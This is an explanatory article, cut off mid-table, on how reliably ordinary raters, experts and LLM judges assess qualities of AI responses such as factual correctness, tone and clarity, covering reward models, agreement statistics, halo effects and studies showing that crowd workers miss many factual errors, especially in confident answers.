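# Which qualities of an AI response ordinary raters can judge reliably

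## What do raters judge, and what are their ratings used for?

Developers of AI chatbots rely heavily on ratings to compare models and to train them. People read a system's responses and score them, or pick the better of two. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind these chatbots, now do much of this rating too. A person who can tell at once that an answer is rude may have no way to tell that it is false. This matters because training pushes a model toward whatever earned high ratings, including any errors the raters missed.

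Suppose a man who takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, asks a chatbot whether he can keep drinking grapefruit juice every morning. The chatbot tells him it was sensible to ask, sympathizes about giving up a breakfast habit, and says he can keep the juice if he takes his tablet at bedtime, because the juice will have worn off by then. The reply is friendly and clear, and it answers his question, but the claim about bedtime is false. Grapefruit disables an enzyme in the gut wall that breaks down simvastatin, and the body needs a day or more to replace it, so the morning juice still raises the level of the drug at night, and with it the risk of muscle damage. A pharmacist would probably catch the error, but most other readers would find the advice plausible and couldn't tell that the reason given for it was false.

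*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI. A minority checked the advice by comparing answers from several models, and some asked an online community before acting. Others acted on the advice only because it was written like a lawyer's and reassured them emotionally.

### Three kinds of judge

An ordinary rater, such as a crowd worker or an everyday user, has no special training in the subject of the response. An expert rater has professional training in the relevant subject or skill. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Whether a person counts as an expert depends on the response, so the pharmacist who catches the grapefruit error is an ordinary rater when judging advice on tenancy law.

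All three appear in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which describes a collection of rated responses built by the chip company NVIDIA. Before rating, about 200 annotators in the United States took an English test, a training course and an exam on 35 sample responses. This trained them in how to rate, but most would still be ordinary raters on medicine or tax. To test a model built with these ratings, the researchers had GPT-4, then a leading model, score answers from 1 to 10. They also asked 12 volunteers with at least undergraduate education in computing or a related field to rank answers to 80 questions. The questions ranged from coding to roleplay, so the volunteers were closer to experts on some than on others. The volunteers agreed only loosely, with a kappa of 0.383, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

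### The qualities

A quality dimension is one aspect of a response that a rater can score by itself. Seven come up throughout the research on ratings.

| Dimension | What the rater decides | What the rater must compare the response with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Are its statements about the world true? | The world, or a reliable source |
| Technical correctness | Does the work hold up by the rules of its field? Does the code run, does the proof go through? | Those rules, and often a test |
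| Tone | Does the manner suit the reader and the occasion? | Nothing beyond the text and the situation |
| Clarity | Can the intended reader follow it? | Nothing beyond the text |
| Relevance | Does it address what the person asked? | The question |
| Completeness | Does it contain everything the person needs? | The question, and often the world |
| Overall preference | Which response is better, all things considered? | Whatever the rater chooses to weigh |

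*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form researchers use to record how they ran an evaluation, groups criteria much as the last column does. Its three groups depend on whether raters assess a text in its own right, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. Factual accuracy is in the third group.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) warn in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* that two experiments that both report "fluency" may have measured different things. "Correctness" is also ambiguous. The HelpSteer guidelines define it as both freedom from mistakes and coverage of everything the instruction requires, so a low score can mean that the response contains a false statement or omits something required.

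One of the worked examples that annotators received shows how hard correctness is to define. The task was to summarise a short passage about blue light and eye damage in two sentences. A response that merely copied the passage's first sentence got 4 out of 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Another summary got full marks for correctness although it added that the damage comes especially from prolonged exposure to screens, and the passage never mentions prolonged exposure. The task also didn't require anyone to check whether the passage itself was accurate.

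Overall preference combines a response's qualities into one judgment, and they are hard to separate afterwards. In the HelpSteer data, ratings of helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with ratings of correctness and at 0.63 with coherence, but only at about 0.25 with length and complexity. These correlations show that raters mark down responses they believe are wrong, but not whether those beliefs are accurate, because the ratings weren't checked against an answer key. A rater who believed the grapefruit reply would have given it high marks for both helpfulness and correctness.

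### From a rating to a trained model

Developers first collect preference data, usually by showing raters two answers to one prompt and having them mark the better one. HH-RLHF, an open collection that many researchers used in 2023, holds about 338,000 conversations of this kind and does not record why a rater preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues instead had annotators score each response on its own, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which produced 37,120 rated samples.

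Next, developers fit a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the standard method, fitting adjusts those numbers until they predict the raters' choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula contains no term for whether the rater was right.

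Next, the language model is trained. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No person needs to look at the responses in this stage, so a mistake that raters made in the first stage can spread to prompts that no rater saw.

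Some methods need fewer steps. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. NVIDIA collected HelpSteer for SteerLM, which trains a model to write responses that match stated scores. A developer using the model can then request a 4 for correctness and get the kind of response that raters thought deserved a 4, whether or not they were right.

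Leaderboards use the same kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues turned their volunteers' rankings into Elo scores, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser was rated higher. Every model started at 1000. Because the order of the comparisons affects the result, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Their SteerLM model ended at 1050 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat at 979. The usual Elo formula, which is the reward model's curve on a different scale, predicts that a model with a 71-point lead wins about 60% of the time. SteerLM actually won 57.5%. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena apply similar arithmetic to visitors' votes. You can't tell from a single score whether a model won because of its accuracy or its tone.

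### Qualities that show and qualities that stay hidden

Economists have studied a similar problem that buyers face. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are hard or costly to judge even after use. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, illustrate all three with a restaurant meal. A diner can read the price before ordering and judge the taste while eating, but even then cannot verify that the ingredients were organic.

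Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples of credence goods. A customer can typically tell whether a service fixed the fault but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

Where a quality falls depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with a medical education may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is needed. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This gap is suggestive at best, because doctors' families may differ from other people in more than knowledge. Simple precautions also help. A driver who asks the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk can at least confirm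 that it was replaced.

People inspect an AI response by reading it. Tone and clarity are therefore search qualities, as is relevance for anyone who can see the question. Completeness is only partly a search quality. The man with the grapefruit juice can see that the reply covers what he asked, but not that it omits a useful fact, that some other statins do not interact with grapefruit. Technical correctness is often an experience quality, since bad code tends to fail when someone runs it.

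How easily someone can detect a factual error depends on the error and on what the person knows. Most adults would notice a wrong capital of France, and someone given the wrong opening time would find out on arriving. The man might not discover the grapefruit error for years, because muscle pain has many causes and he has no reason to connect it with breakfast. The pharmacist would notice the same error on a first reading. It is therefore more useful to define a verifiable quality as one that a given rater can check with the knowledge, time and tools at hand.

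Raters are worse off than buyers in one way, because they seldom use what they rate. For example, they typically score a recipe without cooking it. Unless they have the time and tools to test a response, its experience qualities are as hidden from them as its credence qualities.

People still give opinions on qualities they can't judge reliably. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses. Reviews of doctors and mechanics contained more about credence qualities, and more unsupported claims, than reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. Readers in a follow-up experiment found claims about credence qualities less credible. A standard reward model, however, fits a rating of medical accuracy exactly as it fits a rating of politeness, without discounting it for being harder to judge.

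The economists' division suggests the hypothesis that ordinary raters judge well what they can see in the text itself, and poorly what only outside knowledge or a test can settle. Either part could be wrong. Raters might disagree about tone even though it is fully visible in the text, and most adults might notice many of the factual errors that models make.

### What researchers ask raters to judge

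Researchers do not follow this division in practice. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then analysed the 3,334 papers on open-ended text such as dialogue, summaries and translations. On a hand-labelled sample, the models correctly identified whether a paper used an LLM judge about 95% of the time, and whether it used human raters 90% of the time.

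Researchers most often asked human raters to judge fluency (806 papers), but they asked about relevance (805) and factual truth (778) nearly as often, followed by correctness of outputs (694) and coherence (630). The extraction did not record the raters' training, so an unknown share of the 778 papers on factual truth may have used experts. For LLM judges, the most common criteria were correctness, factual truth, relevance and coherence, in that order. Fluency was not in the top ten for LLM judges, and tone was not in the top ten for either kind of judge. The category that Yang and colleagues added for empathy and emotional appropriateness had only 108 occurrences across both.

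Their 3,334 papers contain little about technical correctness, because the researchers left out code generation and mathematical reasoning, where answers can be checked with a program or an answer key.

LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years. Papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation as well, after adjustment for year, task and conference, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing people. Papers on question answering, the task closest to the grapefruit case, were only about half as likely as others to use human raters.

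Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, only 254 (37%) compared its ratings with people's. Another 179 used both LLM and human judges but reported no comparison. About three quarters of those 179 could have made one with the data they already had, because they had collected ratings from both on at least one shared criterion.

In studies that compared LLM judges with people, Yang and colleagues found that the two sets of ratings correlated moderately on overall quality and poorly on narrower criteria. In 70 papers they read by hand, the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. Readers can see both qualities in the text, so these results suggest that visible qualities are not easy for every judge to rate. The correlations may be low partly because recent models nearly always write fluently, which leaves little real variation for judges to agree about. They also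 do not show whether the LLMs or the people were wrong, because a correlation measures only how closely their ratings match.

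## Does agreement between raters show that they are right?

In NVIDIA's second collection of ratings, annotators agreed more about whether a response was true than about whether it was clear. We would expect the opposite if raters judge best what they can see in the text. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as before, with at least three people scoring each response. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a gap between 0 and 4 as much worse than a gap between 0 and 1.

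| Attribute | Kappa at first | After clearer guidance and quality checks | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Coherence is the closest of the five qualities to clarity, and at every stage the annotators agreed far less about it than about correctness. But kappa, the measure of agreement, depends on how much the responses vary as well as on how closely the annotators match, and it can't show whether they were right. The scores therefore don't establish that ordinary people judge facts well and clarity badly.

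### How kappa corrects for chance

Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as right or wrong, and give the same verdict on 90. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither rater had read the answers. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out verdicts at random, at their usual rates. The result depends heavily on how many answers the raters call wrong.

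| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark the answer right | 45 | 88 |
| Both mark it wrong | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first marks it right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks it right | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each rater marks half the answers as right. By chance, both would choose "right" for 25% of the answers and "wrong" for another 25%, so chance agreement (P_e) is 0.50. The raters' actual agreement of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each rater marks 93% of the answers as right, which raises chance agreement to 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. The same actual agreement of 0.90 is now only 0.03 above chance, out of a possible 0.13, so kappa falls to about 0.23.

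Raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three evaluators who classified 57 medical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomized individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.04 because they classified nearly every trial as randomizing individuals.

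The low value is still useful. Of the 12 answers in the lopsided set that at least one rater marked wrong, both raters marked only 2 wrong. That is a concern for anyone who relies on these raters to find errors, even though their raw agreement is 90%.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales. With two raters and two categories, it gives almost the same result as kappa.

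Statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives the formula as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all verdicts in one category. In the lopsided set this is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so AC1 is 0.77 / 0.87 = 0.89. For the same raw agreement, a lopsided set lowers kappa and raises AC1.

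Zec and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Nobody observes chance agreement directly, so every coefficient assumes some model of it, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) treats a switch from kappa to AC1 as a change of model rather than a fix. The model behind AC1, described in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, assumes that cases are either easy or hard, and that raters always classify the easy ones correctly and guess at the hard ones. It doesn't allow for the grapefruit reply, which most raters would find easy to judge but would judge wrongly.

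The evaluators also classified the design of each medical trial, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues attributed the lopsided classifications to a lack of expertise, as the evaluators couldn't distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. The evaluators therefore reached a fairly high AC1 by defaulting to the same design.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports several measures of agreement, which is safer than reporting one. Scientists judged whether the points in human-written reviews of research papers were correct. Their raw agreement was 85%, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. A reader who saw only the kappa would conclude that the scientists hardly agreed at all, while one who saw only the AC1 would conclude that they nearly always did.

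### Why agreement on coherence looked low

The weighted kappa in HelpSteer2 also depends on how much the scores vary. It uses the same formula, 1 − D_o/D_e, but here D_o is the average squared gap between two raters' scores. If the raters use the scale in the same way, D_e is twice the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of only 0.65, while correctness scores averaged 2.96 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

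If the annotators disagreed equally about all five attributes, with half of all pairs of scores matching and half differing by one point, D_o would be 0.5 for each attribute, and only the spread of scores would differ.

| Attribute | Standard deviation | Kappa under equal disagreement | Actual final kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.845 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.845 | 0.793 |
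| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.407 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.488 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.564 | 0.548 |

The imaginary figures come close to the real ones. The annotators probably differed by about as many points on correctness as on coherence, and kappa was lower for coherence mainly because its scores varied less. This calculation is rough, since the published spreads may describe scores averaged over several annotators, which vary less than single scores. Correcting for that makes the gaps between annotators somewhat larger, but they remain similar across the five attributes.

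A more extreme case appears in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same score 79% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11, meaning that agreement was slightly lower than expected by chance.

The HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement on coherence doesn't show that they judged it well. Perhaps nearly every response was coherent, or perhaps they gave 4s out of habit. Either way, a reward model would learn little from these scores about what makes one response clearer than another.

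### Why agreement on correctness looked high

Wang and colleagues and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations. Three people first scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. The vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped any response whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, along with the other response to the same prompt. This last step removed about 10% of the samples.

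Before cleaning, raters already agreed much more about correctness than about coherence, with kappas of 0.472 and 0.169. Cleaning then raised agreement a great deal. The final filter used only the helpfulness scores, yet it raised kappa for correctness by 0.078, nearly as much as for helpfulness. Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each.

Discarding outliers removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the score of the one rater who knows better. Suppose two ordinary raters give the grapefruit reply a 4 for helpfulness and a pharmacist gives it a 0. Because they disagree, two more ordinary raters score the reply, and both give it a 4. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, which are all 4s, and drop the pharmacist's. If this happened often, the vendor would remove the pharmacist as unreliable.

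The choice of prompts also helped the raters agree. Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code because the annotators lacked programming expertise. This was sensible, but it means the kappa of 0.793 covers little of the technical work that ordinary raters would have struggled with most.

Some of the errors were also easy to spot. One sample response in the annotators' guidelines told a person with eczema that their soul might be tainted. It received 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence, and recognizing the error takes no medical training. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native Persian speakers checked models' answers about idioms and proverbs. They agreed on 94% of the answers from Qwen3-235B, which often invented obviously false expressions, but on only 86.5% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mistakes were more plausible. Models have improved greatly since NVIDIA collected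 its ratings, so raters who agreed closely on the errors of 2024 may agree less on the subtler errors that remain.

Agreement is even easier when the question is narrow. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators read 240 AI-written texts about bushfires. They agreed every time on whether a text explicitly asserted that there had been arrests for arson, which they could judge by finding the statement, without knowing whether it was true. They agreed only 52.5% of the time on whether the text was responsive to the request, with a kappa of 0.122.

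### The halo effect

In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.943, and their kappas were almost identical at every stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy. That is plausible, but a halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the ratings of separate dimensions, would produce the same pattern. An annotator who likes the grapefruit reply may mark it correct because it seems helpful, without checking anything about the drug.

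The definitions of correctness and helpfulness also overlap, since correctness here includes completeness, which is close to helpfulness. A correlation between the two can't separate this overlap from a halo effect. Any halo effect did not extend to every rating, because verbosity correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06. But a high verbosity score isn't praise, so annotators had no reason to give one to a response just because they liked it.

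Research on arguments shows a stronger sign of a halo effect. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 5,285 arguments from debate forums, question-and-answer sites and restaurant reviews. Raters scored each argument's logic, its rhetoric, its contribution to settling the issue and its overall quality. On the debate posts, the correlations between crowd workers' average scores for these dimensions ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. Experts with advanced degrees in linguistics distinguished more between the dimensions.

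Part of that difference may come from averaging. Ten crowd workers rated each argument, compared with one to three experts. Averaging more scores reduces random error, which raises correlations even without a halo effect. Good arguments may also tend to be good in several ways. Still, with a correlation of 0.96, the scores can contain little separate information about logic and rhetoric.

*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) offers a more direct test, designed for LLM judges. It divides texts into those whose reference scores are similar across dimensions and those whose scores differ, such as a well-written text full of mistakes. A judge who rates each dimension independently should be about equally accurate on both groups. If other qualities influence the judge's ratings, accuracy will be lower on the second group. The same test would work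 on people if researchers had reference scores they could trust.

### Random error and shared bias

When a question has one right answer, disagreement reveals error. If two raters disagree on 10 of 100 answers, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. But it could be as low as 5%, if both are wrong about the other 90. High agreement is therefore necessary for high accuracy but doesn't prove it. In the lopsided set above, 20 of the 88 answers that both raters accepted could contain an error like the one about grapefruit, and every coefficient would stay the same.

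Raters who interpret a text differently may disagree without any of them being wrong. Three experts in Ng and colleagues' study read a post that defended government censorship, perhaps ironically, and scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. The expert who gave a 1 saw no irony, while the one who gave a 5 thought the irony strengthened the argument.

Developers often average several ratings to make them more reliable. This works against random error, where one tired annotator scores too high and another too low. It does not work against shared bias, an error that raters make in the same direction. If b is the shared bias and σ is the standard deviation of the random errors, the expected squared error of an average over n raters is

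b² + σ²/n.

Suppose the bias that raters share (b) and the standard deviation of their independent errors (σ) are both one point. The expected squared error is then 2 for a single rater, 1.1 for the average of ten raters and 1.01 for the average of a hundred. Adding more raters can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater when each rater is wrong more often than right. Suppose five raters vote independently on whether an answer is right. If each has a 60% chance of voting correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% in the second.

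A developer can't tell from an overall accuracy of 60% which of these cases applies, because the same people may do well on some questions and badly on others. For example, the members of two groups of raters could all be right 60% of the time on average, but the groups could differ in how well they do on particular questions.

| | All questions equally hard | Half easy, half misleading |
|---|---|---|
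| Chance that a rater is right | 60% on every question | 90% on the easy half, 30% on the misleading half |
| How often two raters agree | 52% | 70% |
| How often a majority of five is right | 68% | 58% |

The group that faces misleading questions agrees more often than the other group, but its majority is right less often, and is even slightly less accurate than a single rater. As the groups grow, the accuracy of this group's majority will approach 50%, because it will be right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every misleading one. The accuracy of the other group's majority will approach 100%.

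People are likely to share errors for several reasons. One is that the same style can mislead many readers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived. James adds that biased guidelines can produce high agreement, that tight deadlines may inflate it by encouraging superficial judgments, and that experts with similar backgrounds may amplify one another's biases.

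LLM judges also share errors, which reduces how much independent evidence they provide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten LLM judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates about 2.2 for its nine judges. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent raters is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of only 0.2 reduces ten raters to about 3.6, and adding more raters can never raise the effective number above 5.

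Comparing LLM judges with human raters may not expose the raters' errors. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that an LLM will agree with human annotators when it repeats their mistakes, and that this limits every test that uses human annotations as its reference.

### What to ask of a study of raters

Readers of a study of raters need to know how much the raters agreed, how accurate they were and by what standard, and in which direction they erred.

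An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used, how widely the scores were spread and what share of ratings the researchers discarded. Agreement can also depend on the rating form. Ng and colleagues cut the number of scores per argument from 15 to 4 and reworded the instructions. The crowd's agreement with reference ratings on whether an argument helped settle the issue reached an alpha of 0.48, compared with 0.13 in an earlier study that used the longer form.

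Measuring raters' accuracy requires a standard that does not come from the same raters. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators rated each response, and a separate team with more expertise and training rated a random sample of 210 responses as a check. This can reveal mistakes that members of the first team have in common, but not those that both teams make.

Even experts' labels can be unreliable. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked factual claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of only 0.39, mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the standard. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had called true and an LLM judge had called false. In 60% of these cases, the LLM was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired,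 when some remained.

The evidence that HelpSteer2's ratings are accurate is indirect. Wang and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known true and false answers. Training a model on the helpfulness ratings with direct preference optimization raised its score from 0.60 to 0.63, which suggests that the ratings contained some information about truth. But the score fell to 0.56 when they used reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to the same data. They suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, so the fall may reflect the test's format more than the quality of the ratings.

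Two raters can be equally accurate and still have very different effects on training, depending on which errors they make. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A rater who accepts all 100 is right 80% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%, because they accept every wrong answer. A stricter rater who rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones is also right 80% of the time, but has a false positive rate of zero. With the stricter rater, the developer loses some good training examples, while the lenient rater's judgments teach the model that all 20 errors are acceptable.

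## How well do ordinary raters judge factual and technical correctness?

Ordinary raters overlook many factual errors in AI responses. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check responses from five language models for mistakes, then checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of the responses that the models wrote in their normal style, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

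The models did everyday tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions from specifications, and answering how-to questions such as how to make sloe gin. Even if every response the crowd marked as wrong really was wrong, the crowd caught only about one in five wrong responses.

The true share is probably lower, because raters also mark errors that aren't there. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 error marks that crowd workers had made in texts generated from structured data. They judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task.

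Lack of time is one likely reason workers missed these errors. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of responses checked, and median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, workers had to look for seven kinds of error and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They could have verified many of the facts this way, but the pay encouraged them to work too quickly to do so.

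The researchers' 20.3% figure is imprecise. They concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and they labelled only 300 responses for each type of error. If they divided these evenly among the five writing styles, each style had about 60, and the 20.3% represents about 12 wrong responses. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.3% and 20.3%.

### Confident answers look more accurate

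Hosking and colleagues suspected that people believe a statement more readily when the writer sounds sure of it, so they varied the writing style. They used four instructions that the raters couldn't see: respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; respond authoritatively and persuasively; use very simple language; or use very complex language. Together with the responses in the normal style, this produced 1,500 responses.

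| Style that the model was told to use | Factual errors reported by the crowd | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones. Averaging more workers' ratings would not remove this bias, because the workers share it. The bias favors responses like the grapefruit reply, which gives its false reason without hedging.

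Each style had about 60 responses, so the figures for the two styles may represent only 6 and 14 wrong responses, and the cautious style may not really halve the error rate. It could plausibly help, though, because cautious responses tended to be shorter and so had fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% in the normal style, and the table leaves these refusals out.

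Difficult vocabulary had much less influence than confidence. The crowd reported errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex responses.

The bias also affected how often raters reported repetition, which they can notice without outside knowledge. In authoritative responses, the crowd reported repetition 1.2% of the time and the researchers 10.5%. In the normal style, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. A confident style therefore probably makes people read less critically in general, as well as making particular facts more believable.

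*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. It also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers increased people's confidence even when they were less accurate. However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people's trust increased when a model expressed a medium level of uncertainty, so the most confident wording may not always be the most persuasive. Readers may see a model that admits some doubt as more honest, and then believe the rest of what it writes.

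### Do errors lower the overall score?

In preference data, a factual error matters only if it changes which response the rater prefers. Hosking and colleagues studied this in an earlier experiment with 900 responses, some written by people and the rest by four models. One group of crowd workers marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
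- claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresentation of the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then predicted these scores from the error marks with a lasso regression, which gives zero weight to marks that add little to the prediction. Six types of error received some weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The types with no weight were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of responses, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful content.

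The people who gave the overall scores may not have noticed the errors, rather than not caring about them. Different people had marked the errors, and nobody had asked the scorers to check anything. When Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the workers who had looked for errors, those scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports this explanation. Participants read a model's reasoning, which sometimes contained a deliberate flaw. Those who flagged the flaw reported much lower trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. Omitted steps were the hardest flaws to detect. Participants who agreed with the model's conclusion were less likely to examine its reasoning and trusted the model more, even when the reasoning was flawed.

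Hosking and colleagues also tested for a halo effect by sometimes replacing a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant, but its statements are no less true, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers were paying attention, since they rated the replacement lower than the other response in the pair over 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the replacements, apparently because they had already decided that those responses were bad.

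The workers agreed least on factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64, and most on refusals, with 0.94. Hosking and colleagues call these scores good, but AC1 tends to be high when errors are rare. Two people who each marked 16% of responses as false at random would reach an AC1 of about 0.63.

The crowd also reported factual errors more often in texts written by people (8.3%) than in texts from any of the four models (4.2% to 6.9%). Nobody checked whether the human texts contained more errors. The crowd missed many of the models' errors in the later experiment, so its comparison between people and models can't be relied on.

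### What happens when researchers plant the errors?

Researchers who insert errors themselves know which answers are wrong without relying on labels made afterwards. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) chose 40 general questions that most people could understand, leaving out mathematics, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question: a correct one, three with factual errors of increasing severity, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. It wrote each kind at about 100 words and again at about 50, making 12 answers per question. Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers and edited those that lacked the requested mistakes.

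Wu and Aji paired every version with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. 377 crowd workers in the United States picked the better answer or declared a tie. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not selected for knowledge of the subjects in the questions. They were mostly ordinary raters with more education, so they are listed as graduates in the table.

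Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings. A gap in Elo predicts how often one version should beat another, with a tie counting as half a win. For the crowd, the correct answer led the one with several major errors by 1091 to 1025, so its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−66/400)) = 0.59.

| Version | Crowd's Elo | Correct answer's expected score against it | Graduates' Elo | Correct answer's expected score against it |
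|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | | 1162 | |
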